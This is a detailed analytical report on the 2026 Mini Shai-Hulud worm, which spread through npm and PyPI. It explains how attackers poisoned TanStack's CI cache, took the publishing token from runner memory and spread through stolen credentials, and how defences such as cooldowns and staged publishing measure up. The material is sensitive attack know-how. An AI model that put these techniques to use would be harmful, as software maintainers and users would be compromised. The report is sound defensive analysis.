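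The worm soon reached two more registries. Malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library AI developers use to organise model training, appeared on PyPI. Malicious versions of packages from the customer-service company Intercom appeared on npm and on Packagist, the registry for PHP. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Weekly Analysis* (2026) cites a count of roughly 1,800 GitHub repositories that the worm created with stolen credentials in two days.

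It is less clear how the worm got from SAP to Intercom. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) attributes the Intercom infection to identity tokens stolen from SAP's builds. That seems unlikely, because such tokens soon expire and could not have been used to publish Intercom's package. More likely, the worm stole a longer-lived credential from a machine that had installed an SAP package.

### TanStack, 11 May

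TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, used trusted publishing, so its releases did not depend on a stored npm token. On 11 May attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote an account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces.

The attacker started preparing at 17:16 UTC on 10 May by making a fork, or personal copy, of TanStack's repository. They renamed it so it would not appear in a search for forks, then added a malicious file of about 30,000 lines under a fake identity imitating Anthropic's Claude. At about 10:49 the next morning they opened a pull request, a proposal to add their changes to TanStack, with a dull title about simplifying a build. They had probably tried earlier, because SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* lists three uploads shortly after midnight that each started the same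 vulnerable workflow.

TanStack's ordinary tests did not run on the pull request, because they need a maintainer's approval when a newcomer submits code. But another workflow, which measured how large TanStack's code would be, used a trigger that skips approval. It fetched and built the attacker's version, which ran the malicious file. By 11:29 the malware had saved tampered files in the repository's shared cache. Two minutes later the attacker removed every change from the pull request, so that it would look empty to anyone who checked it afterwards, then closed it and deleted the branch.

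Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the tampered cache, and at 19:20 the malware began publishing. Another merge had already started a second release run, and at 19:26 that run published a second malicious version of each package.

TanStack had no alarm of its own. An outside researcher posted a full analysis on its GitHub page at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. Linsley credits the discovery in one place to a researcher using the name carlini, who opened the report, and in another to Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) credits StepSecurity's automated package scanner, so carlini and StepSecurity may have found the malware independently.

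TanStack could not remove the malware itself because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, and this applied to nearly all of the 42. The rule protects projects from suddenly losing a dependency. TanStack marked the malicious releases as deprecated and asked npm to take them down. Linsley says that having to rely on npm added hours to the time that people could install them.

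### Three known weaknesses

The attack needed three weaknesses. The first was the workflow that ran outsiders' code. Its author had seen the danger and put the risky work in a separate job with read-only permissions and a comment calling it untrusted.

The second was the cache, where TanStack's builds saved downloaded packages under a label calculated from the project's lock file. Later builds with the same lock file restored those packages. Because the lock file is public, the attacker could work out the label the release workflow would use. The workflow that measured code size shared a cache with the release workflow, so it could save tampered files under that label. Read-only permissions did not prevent this, because the runner saves to the cache with a separate internal credential that those permissions do not cover.

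Finally, the release workflow had permission to request an identity token, as trusted publishing requires. Once the malware was running inside that workflow, it read the memory of the program that ran the build, took the token and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow skipped its own publishing step because the malware had broken the tests.

Defenders already knew about all three techniques. PyPI's security guide warned against this type of trigger. The researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the Ultralytics attacker used cache poisoning later that year. The script that read the runner's memory was a word-for-word copy of one from a March 2025 attack on a popular GitHub tool, including the comment that credited its source.

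Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company's software found the weakness in TanStack on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, when it mapped the route from the size-measuring workflow to the release workflow. The company alerted its clients over the following week. Linsley's account doesn't mention a warning, and lists the failure to audit these workflows among TanStack's mistakes. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack admitted in a later post that it had been too careless and considered restricting pull requests.

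TanStack could have kept trusted publishing and avoided this attack by building and publishing in separate jobs, as PyPI's guide recommends. The malware would then have run in a job with no access to the identity token. It could still have tampered with the finished files, but the tests failed, so the publishing job would not have needed to start.

Semgrep thinks the attackers study each published account of an attack and adapt to it. The TanStack attack fits that view, since npm had spent eight months persuading projects to give up stored tokens and this attack did not need one. But the attackers still had to find a project with a badly configured workflow. With a stored token, they could have skipped most of the preparation.

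### How the worm spread from TanStack

The infected TanStack packages stole cloud passwords, SSH keys, and npm and GitHub tokens from people who installed them. The malware then looked up the victim's other packages and infected those. It could also delete a victim's files if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. The malware reached devices at OpenAI.

Semgrep found that the worm altered new packages in two ways. On a build runner, it added a dependency that led to the attackers' code. If it had an npm token, it copied itself into the package and added a pre-install script. Inside GitHub Actions, the worm could also use the runner's identity token to publish through the victim's trusted publisher, as it had at TanStack.

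The worm could also spread to people who never installed a package. Using a GitHub token, it added itself to every repository the token could change, along with settings for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. These settings made Claude Code run the worm at the start of a session and VS Code run it when someone opened the project's folder. Both programs let a project's settings start other programs, so the attackers did not have to deceive a language model.

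The table separates the parts of the outbreak by who or what carried the attack to each group of packages.

| Packages | First malicious release (UTC) | Way in | How the attack moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 11 May, 19:20 | Tampered cache in the release workflow | Operator; publishing was automatic |
| UiPath | 11 May, evening | Unclear | Probably operator |
| Mistral AI on npm | 11 May, 22:45 | A developer's device | Self-spreading, but the copies did not work |
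| Mistral AI on PyPI | 12 May, after midnight | Apparently the same device | Unclear |
| Guardrails AI on PyPI | 12 May, about 01:00 | An employee's stolen GitHub token | Probably operator |
| OpenSearch and smaller publishers | Overnight | Credentials from earlier victims | Self-spreading |

The entry for UiPath, which sells automation software, relies on Semgrep's analysis. Semgrep concluded that the attackers hit UiPath's packages directly while the worm was spreading from TanStack.

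### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

Mistral (2026) blames an automated worm connected with TanStack for the malicious versions of its packages. The company found that a developer device was affected but found no impact on its infrastructure. The worm published three versions each of three npm packages. According to the advisory that CIRCL reproduces, these versions were online from 22:45 until 01:53 UTC but could not harm anyone, because the script meant to start the malware pointed to the wrong filename.

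The same mistake may have disabled other infected packages. Semgrep's description of how the worm used npm tokens matches the files in Mistral's packages, and many of the smaller publishers probably lost control of their packages in the same way. If those copies were broken too, they would have added to the count of malicious versions without infecting anyone. This might partly explain why the worm had begun to slow by 12 May, although revoking tokens and removing packages would also have slowed it.

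The PyPI version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. When loaded on Linux, the library downloaded and ran a second program that stole credentials. Anyone using the library to call Mistral's models would have loaded it. PyPI removed this version after about three hours.

Version 2.4.6 of the mistralai package on PyPI did not come from Mistral's release process. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the project's repository contains no tag, code change or release run for that version. Semgrep thought the PyPI release was a separate attack because its malware was quite different from the worm on npm. Mistral's explanation seems at least as good, since one developer could easily have held credentials for both registries and the releases came out within a few hours of each other. But a person, rather than the worm itself, may have uploaded the PyPI version using credentials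 the worm had stolen. The PyPI malware was an ordinary credential stealer, and nothing in Semgrep's description suggests that it could infect other packages.

Guardrails AI makes a Python framework for building AI applications. An attacker published a malicious version of the framework, 0.10.1, at about 18:00 Pacific time on 11 May. Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, reports that someone had stolen an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. Those workflows exposed the secrets the attacker needed to publish on PyPI. Trusted publishing might not have stopped this attack, because the attacker could perhaps have started the publishing workflow too.

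Researchers found the release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it. According to the statement in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, Guardrails AI saw no requests to its own servers from version 0.10.1. This suggests that few people used that version, but it is weak evidence that no credentials were stolen, because the malware could send them to the attackers without the victim's program ever contacting Guardrails AI.

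GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* contains a second entry, dated 19 May, and GitLab's database has an identical one for mistralai. Both entries describe a hijacked npm account and charting packages, so they are probably misfiled notices about a different wave rather than evidence of a second break-in at either company.

### Reconciling the counts

The security company Mend, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, counts 403 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI over 11 and 12 May. Semgrep gives the same total, though the introduction to its article mistakenly says "400+ packages" instead of versions. The security company Aikido found at least 373 versions of 169 packages, according to The Stack.

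Aikido's list has only three fewer packages, so most of the 30 missing versions probably belong to packages it had already listed. It includes 83 TanStack versions, one fewer than TanStack itself confirmed, which suggests that Aikido counted before the list was complete. The higher total of 403 is therefore better, but it includes at least nine Mistral versions on npm that could not run.

Much of the total comes from repeated releases of the same packages. Aikido's list includes 87 malicious versions from Squawk, a set of aviation libraries. Those and the TanStack versions make up almost half of the entries.

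The number of packages is also a weak measure of the worm's ability to spread. TanStack accounts for 42 of the 172, and Semgrep attributes 57 to UiPath. If the attackers hit UiPath directly, automatic spread explains at most 73 packages, or about 42% of the total. That is still a real outbreak, but it started from packages with millions of weekly downloads and fell far short of the tenfold growth per generation in the invented example of an undefended registry.

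### Why the attestations were valid

The malicious TanStack versions carried valid and entirely accurate provenance attestations. They identified GitHub's hosted runners and TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch as the source of the releases.

The signatures were also real. npm's attestations rely on Sigstore, a public service that lets a workflow sign a release after proving its identity. The malware had TanStack's identity token, so it could sign releases as TanStack's release workflow. Microsoft (2026) describes similar attestations from a later wave as forgeries, which is misleading if it suggests that someone faked a signature. Snyk explained that the signatures were legitimate because the attackers had compromised the build pipeline.

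But the attestations could not show that the workflow had run hostile code. Even users who checked for TanStack's exact repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious versions.

According to SLSA (2026), npm's provenance attestations reach Build Level 2 of SLSA, a set of graded security requirements for software builds, not Level 3 as several reports, including Semgrep's, had said. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot tamper with a cache that another uses, influence a later build in some other way, or reach the secrets used for signing. The TanStack attack violated all three of these isolation rules.

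SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the correction is right, because a build service that met those requirements would have stopped the tampered cache from reaching the release workflow. SLSA also acknowledges that Level 3 has limits. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow, so it must trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolation also does not help if the attacker first changes the project's source code or build instructions.

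This happened to Red Hat, the business-software company, on 1 June. According to Unit 42, an attacker used an employee's hijacked GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. The attacker then started workflows that requested identity tokens, and published malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages. An isolated build would also have turned that code into packages. The Red Hat packages and TanStack's 42 together suggest that Santos-Grueiro's count of 46 packages infected through trusted publishers is too low.

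### What provenance still helps with

Attestations are more useful for investigating an attack than for deciding whether to install a package. TanStack's attestations pointed to the release workflow, which made a stolen laptop or leaked npm token unlikely and probably saved time. The team identified the faulty workflow and the tampered cache by 21:30, less than two hours after the first report.

Before the attack, Lupin & Holmes used provenance to work out who was exposed. After its software found the weakness in one TanStack repository, it could look for packages whose attestations listed that repository and warn the clients who used them. Package names alone would not have shown who was exposed, because only 42 of TanStack's 295 packages received malicious versions.

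There was no release run for mistralai 2.4.6, which showed that somebody had published it outside the project's normal process. Missing attestations had shown the same at Nx. Users can guard against such releases by refusing any that lack the expected provenance. That would stop an attacker who has only a stolen token, and an impostor such as the fake torchtriton package, but not an attack like the one on TanStack.

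TanStack had another warning sign, which standard tools for checking attestations ignore. Both release runs failed because of failed tests, yet each had published 42 packages. The first run failed eight seconds after its packages appeared. An alarm for packages published by a failed run could have sounded before 19:21, five minutes before the second batch and almost half an hour before the researcher's report. SLSA recommends such an alarm, but it would catch only careless attackers. Linsley thought TanStack was lucky that this attacker broke the tests, because otherwise the malicious releases might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

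SLSA also suggests having independent organisations rebuild packages from the published source. The rebuilders would not share TanStack's cache, so their copies would differ from the malicious ones. This works best for software whose build produces identical files every time, and somebody has to pay for the second build.

### The @antv wave and the cancelled tokens

On 19 May, malicious versions of hundreds more npm packages appeared. Most of the packages belonged to AntV, a collection of data-visualisation tools from the Chinese company Ant Group, or to related projects. Socket counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, starting at 01:56 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*. SafeDep counted 637 versions of 317 packages and found that the main burst lasted 22 minutes.

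The wave came through a single maintainer's account, atool, which had access to roughly 70 times as many packages as the average npm maintainer controlled in 2018. The malware could steal credentials and infect further packages, but the wave was large mostly because the attackers chose this account. One affected package, echarts-for-react, had more than a million downloads a week.

Microsoft found that the malware stopped immediately unless it was on a Linux machine running GitHub Actions. This would have limited it to build runners, which are more likely than ordinary laptops to hold publishing rights. Snyk describes the malware as running on developers' machines too, so there may have been more than one version. Microsoft also counted over 2,200 public repositories that the malware had created in victims' accounts to hold stolen data.

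npm responded the same day by cancelling every granular token that could publish without a second factor. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, put the number at 61,274. It also reported that GitHub had removed 640 malicious packages. This is almost certainly a count of versions, since it is one more than Socket's total.

The cancellation made all the attackers' stolen npm tokens of this type useless, including any saved from earlier attacks, without npm having to work out which ones they had. But the cancellation also stopped automated releases at projects that had done nothing wrong. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that their maintainers had to create new tokens before publishing could resume. The new tokens could also skip the second factor, so malware still on a build machine could steal and use them.

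npm had taken a similar step in 2018, when it revoked all tokens after the eslint-scope attack. In 2026 the measure covered less of the problem. It did nothing about stolen PyPI or GitHub tokens, and it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, which used no stored npm token at all. npm advised maintainers to move to trusted publishing, which TanStack already used.

### The source code and the later copies

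The worm's source code appeared on GitHub a week before the @antv wave. Akamai dates its release to 12 May, the day after the attack on TanStack. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* found it in two repositories, apparently under hijacked accounts, and attributed the release to TeamPCP. The code came with detailed instructions, and the group promised money to people who used it in attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*. GitHub removed the repositories, but other users had already copied them.

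Within a few days, at least one other attacker had used the code against npm developers, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*. People could already extract the worm from infected packages, but with the TanStack version they had to get through three layers of obfuscation. The readable code came with instructions and spared them that work.

Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) describes the release as a way for the group to hide. If many people use the same worm, investigators will find it harder to tell which attacks are TeamPCP's. The promised rewards suggest the group also wanted attention, or more attacks.

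Since 12 May, similar code, the *Dune* names and the method of spreading have been much weaker evidence that TeamPCP was behind an attack, because anyone could have copied them.

Secret keys are still good evidence of who is behind an attack, as they were for the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. Wiz attributed the April wave to TeamPCP with high confidence because the malware used the same public encryption key as earlier attacks on Checkmarx and on a tool from the password manager Bitwarden. Semgrep found a second key in the TanStack version. If the worm lost contact with its main server, it searched GitHub for a new address and accepted only one signed with the matching private key. Anyone who redirects the worm this way must hold that private key or be working with someone who does.

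Reuse of both keys points to TeamPCP, since a sensible imitator would replace them, but new keys don't rule the group out because it could replace them too. According to Semgrep, the UiPath infections used the same servers as the TanStack ones but a different campaign key. When the keys are new, investigators have to look for shared servers or for credentials that only the original thieves are likely to have had.

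Microsoft's report on the @antv wave describes the attacker only as a "threat actor". The features it lists, such as the method of stealing secrets and a *Dune* phrase written backwards, could all have come from the published code. Unit 42 groups the Red Hat attack with Mini Shai-Hulud, and Microsoft uses the label "Mini Shai-Hulud variant" for malware in a later attack on more than 400 packages, including the popular storage library keyv. These labels identify a family of malware, which more than one attacker has used since May 2026.

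## New defaults for installing and publishing packages, and evidence on whether they work

In June 2026, GitHub changed two default settings that had helped the attack on TanStack succeed a month earlier. In July, npm stopped running install scripts automatically, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, began waiting three days before suggesting a new release. pnpm, a popular alternative to npm's package manager, already had a one-day wait by default.

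The table separates defaults from options that users must turn on, because defaults protect even people who have never heard of them.

| Change | Since | Step it interrupts | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule against weaker publication evidence | November 2025 | Installing a release published with stolen credentials | Users who turn it on |
| Staged publishing on npm | May 2026 | Publishing an infected release | Maintainers who turn it on |
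| Block on fetching outsiders' code | June 2026 | Getting into a project's build | Every project that doesn't opt out |
| Read-only cache for untrusted workflows | June 2026 | Moving from a minor workflow to the release workflow | Every project on GitHub Actions |
| 72-hour freeze on changed accounts | June 2026 | Publishing from a hijacked npm account | Owners of high-impact accounts |
| Install scripts off | July 2026 | Running the payload | Users of npm 12 |
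| Three-day cooldown in Dependabot | July 2026 | Adopting a new release | Every Dependabot user who doesn't opt out |
| One-day cooldown in pnpm | pnpm 11 | Installing a new release | Users of pnpm 11 and 12 |
| Cooldown in npm | npm 11 | Installing a new release | Users who turn it on |

### Build workflows and hijacked accounts

The TanStack attacker began by getting a workflow to fetch and build an outsider's code. Workflows usually fetch code with checkout, a standard GitHub tool. Since June, according to GitHub, checkout has blocked code from outsiders' forks in the types of workflow that attackers exploit most often, unless a project opts out. GitHub made the same change to older versions, so projects that had not updated the tool got the protection too.

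TanStack might well have opted out, since whoever wrote its workflow thought read-only permissions were enough. The cache change would have been more useful because it doesn't rely on the project's judgement. A workflow that outsiders can trigger can still read the shared cache, but it can no longer alter the files that other workflows will use. The attacker could still have run code in TanStack's size-measuring workflow, but could not have left tampered files for the release workflow.

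Neither change would have helped Nx, whose attackers put commands in the title of a pull request. GitHub's new policies on who may start a workflow, and with which triggers, could have stopped them, but a project has to set them up. Nothing GitHub changed in June prevents malware already running inside a release workflow from reading the identity token in memory. GitHub is testing a firewall for build runners that might catch the theft, but for now it only records traffic.

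npm also made hijacked accounts harder to use. If the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code, npm now makes the account read-only for 72 hours. The axios attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account, according to Santos-Grueiro. The freeze might therefore have given the maintainer three days to notice. An attacker who knows about the rule can leave the address alone, at least if they already have a way to log in.

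### Staged publishing

With staged publishing, npm holds the finished package in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, either on npm's website or from the command line. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining this with trusted publishing, so that the build workflow submits the package automatically and a maintainer approves it later from a trusted device.

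The combination also needs the maintainer to restrict the trusted publisher to staging, which makes npm reject any attempt by that workflow to publish directly. Otherwise, malware in the workflow could bypass staging. The restriction would have held TanStack's 84 malicious versions for a maintainer's approval.

It is harder to know whether the maintainer would have approved them. The malware came from the cache, so somebody who checked only TanStack's source code would have found nothing wrong. The maintainers had also just merged changes that started the release workflow, and they may have been expecting a release. But the workflow's tests had failed, and a second batch of 42 packages would have joined the queue six minutes after the first. Staged publishing gives people a chance to notice such things, though it works less well if they get used to approving dozens of packages at a time.

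Requiring a maintainer to approve each release interrupts automatic spread, whatever the maintainer decides. Shai-Hulud could publish within seconds of finding a token, but a worm that has to wait for a person at every project will spread slowly, and security companies will probably find it before it gets far. An attacker who controls both the maintainer's account and the second factor can still approve a release, but only by hand.

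### npm 12 and install scripts

Almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). SANDWORM_MODE was an exception because its first stage ran when a program loaded the package.

npm 12 skips install scripts that the project has not approved, and it blocks two other ways of running code during installation. One is the automatic compilation of any package that contains binding.gyp, a file of build instructions. Attackers had used these files to run code without an install script, which evaded scanners that only looked for scripts.

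The other way involved packages installed from Git repositories or web addresses instead of the registry. npm 12 refuses packages from either source by default. GitHub (2026) explains that a package from Git could include a settings file that replaced the Git program with one the attacker chose, which ran even if the user had turned install scripts off.

A developer who upgrades can list the packages with blocked scripts, approve the ones the project needs, and save the approvals with the project's code so that colleagues get them too. Image processors such as sharp, and tools such as Playwright that download a browser, usually need approval. If nobody approves a script, npm prints a warning and finishes the installation. The program may fail later, when it tries to load a component that npm never compiled. Companies can choose a stricter setting that stops the installation instead.

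The approvals are a weak point. npm shows the command that a script would run, but not which files it would read or where it would connect. A user whose program has just broken has good reason to approve whatever is on the list. Gooding also says that npm 12 protects against malicious versions of packages the user has *not already approved*, so a hijacked release of an approved package could presumably still run its script.

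heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* lists malicious code in the package itself, hijacked accounts and typosquatting among the problems that npm 12 leaves unsolved. The change still helps, because many machines install packages that they never load. A build runner that installs a project's dependencies to check their licences, for example, would no longer run the malware.

### How many people use npm 12

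GitHub does not seem to have published an adoption rate for npm 12. The best clue is the copy of npm included with Node.js, which most developers probably use because replacing it takes an extra step.

npm (2026) asked the Node.js team to include version 12 in Node 24 and Node 26, "where most users actually are", instead of saving it for the next major version. It argued that Node's rules allow a disruptive change in a long-term release when the reason is security. It also acknowledged that earlier attempts to do this had caused disputes.

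By October the request had not succeeded. Node 26.11.0 came with npm 11.20.0, according to Realtime JSer.info's *Node.js 26.11.0 (Current)* (2026). Node 26 became the new long-term support version on 28 October, and its maintainers plan to support it until April 2029. Lau's *Node.js 26.13.0 (LTS)* (2026) mentions no change to npm. The next day, Gonzaga's *Node.js 27.0.0-alpha.0.0.0 (Alpha)* (2026) listed the move to npm 12.1.0 among the breaking changes in an early test version of Node 27.

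So someone who installed the recommended version of Node in November 2026 most likely got npm 11, which warns about install scripts but still runs them. They could upgrade separately to npm 12, which supports recent releases of Node 22, 24 and 26. The people who upgrade are probably those who already worry about install scripts, and some of them had turned the scripts off years ago.

Attackers apparently still considered install scripts useful despite the new default. Less than a month after npm 12 came out, a worm called ChainDrop started from a pre-install script. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that it infected 444 packages in under four hours.

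### Cooldowns, strict and loose

A cooldown works because registries usually remove malicious releases quickly. Suppose version 1.4.0 of a package is a year old and an attacker publishes 1.4.1 at noon. A project that accepts any 1.4 version and installs its packages at 12:05 would normally get 1.4.1. With a one-day cooldown it gets 1.4.0 instead, and by the time the cooldown on 1.4.1 ends at noon the next day, the registry has probably deleted it.

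The effect of a cooldown depends on what the package manager does when no version is old enough. pnpm's default cooldown is *loose*, so it installs the new release anyway if nothing older fits. If the user sets the cooldown explicitly, recent versions of pnpm make it *strict* and refuse to install the release. Recent versions also check the versions already recorded in the lock file. Version 12, a complete rewrite released in August, kept these settings (pnpm, 2026).

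In npm, users have to turn the cooldown on and can exempt packages from it. npm 12 changed many other defaults but left the cooldown off. Several other package managers also offer an optional cooldown, including uv for Python. Cooldowns can help when AI tools fetch their own dependencies. The LiteLLM release that reached FutureSearch's engineer was minutes old, so the tool that fetched it would have picked an earlier release if it had used a cooldown.

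Dependabot opens pull requests that propose newer versions rather than installing them, and a maintainer or an automatic rule accepts each one. Its three-day default delays those pull requests but has no effect on a developer who types an install command, or on a build runner that fetches the latest version by itself.

PyPI closed a related gap on 22 July 2026. It now refuses new files once a release is 14 days old, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert. A Python release can consist of several files, and PyPI used to accept new ones at any time, so an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a version that had been available for years. A tool that checked only the version's age would have let the file through.

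### Replaying 41 malicious releases

The best test of cooldowns so far is a study by Santos-Grueiro, who reconstructed 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. For each attack, a public report named the malicious versions and attributed them to stolen credentials. The attacker had only a publishing token in six attacks and controlled the maintainer's account in the other six. Together, the attacks produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages.

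The registries had deleted these releases, so Santos-Grueiro used advisories and the victims' reports to work out how long each had been online. The median was 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days.

A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, so the study couldn't count it as blocked by any cooldown. All the others were removed within 2.5 days, so a strict three-day cooldown would have blocked the same 40.

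These results are good, but the sample is small and uneven. Santos-Grueiro took only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many, such as Shai-Hulud, while nine of the 41 releases come from a single incident in 2021. The results are similar when counted by incident, though, with the one-day cooldown blocking every malicious release in 10 of the 12 incidents.

The removal times are also rough. Only 17 are exact, and 20 are upper limits, so the registry may have removed those releases sooner. That error would make cooldowns look worse than they are. More seriously, the sample contains only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about. A malicious release that nobody noticed for a month would be the worst case for a cooldown, and the least likely to have a detailed public account.

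Santos-Grueiro also collected every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 that concerned an attack on an established package. These advisories covered 4,229 malicious versions. GitHub published an advisory within a day of release for 76% of these versions and within seven days for 83%. Advisories often appear after npm has removed the malware, so these figures probably understate what a cooldown would have blocked. Even so, they suggest that the 88% and 98% from the reconstructed attacks are somewhat too high.

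The study excluded attacks in which the attacker controls a project's build workflow, such as the TanStack attack. This matters little for cooldowns, which depend only on a release's age. A one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious mistralai release on PyPI regardless of how the attacker got in.

### pnpm's rule against weaker evidence

The exclusion matters much more for the study's other subject, an optional pnpm rule meant to catch releases published with stolen credentials. The rule looks for releases with weaker evidence of their origin than earlier ones had. In pnpm 10, it ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, those with only a provenance attestation next, and those with neither lowest. It blocks any version that ranks below the best earlier release of the same package. Axios had previously published through a trusted publisher, and the attacker's two versions had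 neither form of evidence, so the rule would have blocked both.

The rule flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases, from five of the 12 incidents. In the other seven, including LiteLLM, the package had never published any evidence, so the rule had no earlier evidence to compare with the malicious releases. Two of the 17 are Ultralytics releases on PyPI, which pnpm doesn't support, so Santos-Grueiro applied an equivalent rule to them.

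A one-day cooldown would also have stopped 12 of the 17 releases, because they were gone within a day. The other five, from eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, are the only ones of the 41 that the cooldown would have missed, so in theory the two measures together stop all 41. But Santos-Grueiro had no direct record that those five releases lacked provenance and inferred it from other facts.

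With the access they had, the attackers could also have gotten 15 of the 17 releases past the rule. For 13 of these, they would only have needed to publish with provenance from a repository of their own, because pnpm checks whether a release has provenance but not whether the provenance names the right repository. For the other two, both axios releases, the attacker controlled the account and could have replaced its trusted publisher. The count of 17 therefore reflects attackers who didn't know or care about a rule that few people used. The rule does nothing against an attack like the one on TanStack, where the evidence was genuine.

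Of the 1,654 attacked packages in the advisories, 17.5% had published evidence before the attack. The true share could be from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the data. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

### Why the rule blocks honest releases

To measure how disruptive the rule is, Santos-Grueiro turned it on in pnpm 10.29.3 and tried to resolve the latest versions of about 2,000 npm packages. pnpm blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). In nearly all these cases, the problem was a dependency rather than the package itself.

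Fourteen of the 16 failures among popular packages came from one release, version 6.3.1 of semver, a package that compares version numbers and has about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a security flaw in the current 7.x series and published the fix with provenance. The next month, one of them made the same fix for people still using the 6.x series and published it by hand, without provenance. pnpm compares a release with everything published before it, so it treats this security fix as a possible takeover.

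The package uuid shows how arbitrary the result can be. On 29 April 2026, its maintainers released a security fix for three older series. They published two of the releases through their trusted publisher and the third, 13.0.1, by hand, and pnpm blocks only that one. Five days later, they published the fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepts that version.

One remedy is to compare a release only with earlier ones in the same series. This would let through uuid 13.0.1 and semver 6.3.1, but also the malicious axios 0.30.4, because the maintainers had published the previous 0.30 release by hand too. A pnpm maintainer rejected the idea because someone with a stolen token can publish in any series.

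Another remedy is to stop checking old releases. With a 30-day cutoff, none of the popular packages fail, because semver 6.3.1 is more than three years old. Skipping it is probably safe, since npm would probably have removed it by now if it were malicious. This looks like the better compromise, although 19 of the recently updated packages still fail.

Users can also exempt a release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the rule turned on, and 37% of them had at least one exemption. Most named an exact version, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages. A user who exempts all of axios to install one legitimate release also exempts any malicious release published later.

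Newer versions of pnpm add staged publishing as a fourth grade, above the others, so if a maintainer tries it for one release and publishes the next one normally, pnpm will refuse the second.

### Who turned on Dependabot's cooldown

Dependabot's cooldown was optional before July 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured how many projects used it. The study started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, using stars as a rough measure of popularity. Removing inactive projects and those without a working Dependabot configuration left 1,462.

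In the ten months after the option appeared in July 2025, 135 of these projects (9.2%) turned it on. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026. The attack on axios at the end of March may have prompted some projects to turn it on, but the study can't show whether it did.

Projects that turned the cooldown on kept it, except for three belonging to the package manager Homebrew, which temporarily removed it when Dependabot stopped opening pull requests. Of the 244 configurations with a general delay, 64% used seven days, and very few set different delays for large and small updates.

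The researchers read the discussion around each decision and found a stated reason in 92 cases. Security was among the reasons in 83 of these. In 43, the project was responding to a warning from a program that checks configuration files for security mistakes, such as zizmor, so the idea of adding a cooldown often didn't come from the maintainers.

Projects with more contributors, more Dependabot pull requests and a published security policy were more likely to adopt the cooldown, so it seems to have reached mainly well-staffed projects that already paid attention to security. Obscure packages with one busy maintainer, where a worm can stay unnoticed for longer, probably adopted it less often, but the study covered only popular repositories.

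An adoption rate of 9% would barely slow a worm. In the invented example of a registry with no defences, each infected package led to ten more. If 9% of installs respected a cooldown that outlasted the malicious release, that number would fall to 9.1. Cooldowns alone would need to cover more than 90% of installs to bring it below one. If most users also blocked install scripts, which cut the number to two in the same example, cooldowns would need to cover just over half of installs. Only a default is likely to reach that many people. Dependabot has a three-day cooldown by default, but npm's own cooldown is still off unless the user turns it on.

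Tanaka and colleagues counted settings but didn't count the attacks those settings prevented, and they point out that their data doesn't show that seven days is the best choice. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, three days would have been enough.

### Do cooldowns delay security fixes?

The most common objection to cooldowns is that they delay good releases along with bad ones. A seven-day cooldown leaves a serious flaw open for a week after its fix comes out, and in that time attackers can read the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw.

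GitHub says that Dependabot delays only routine updates and still proposes security updates immediately. This avoids most of the problem of delayed security fixes, provided that GitHub knows the release is a security fix. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, or publishes the release a few days before the advisory, the release is not exempt from the delay.

Package managers leave more to the user. npm now prints a warning when the cooldown blocks a fix that its own security check recommends, and the user can then make an exception. By default, pnpm installs a new release despite the cooldown if no older release meets the project's version requirement. The projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied could exempt chosen packages, but only five of the 251 configurations listed any exemptions. Some projects exempted cryptographic libraries because they wanted those fixes at once.

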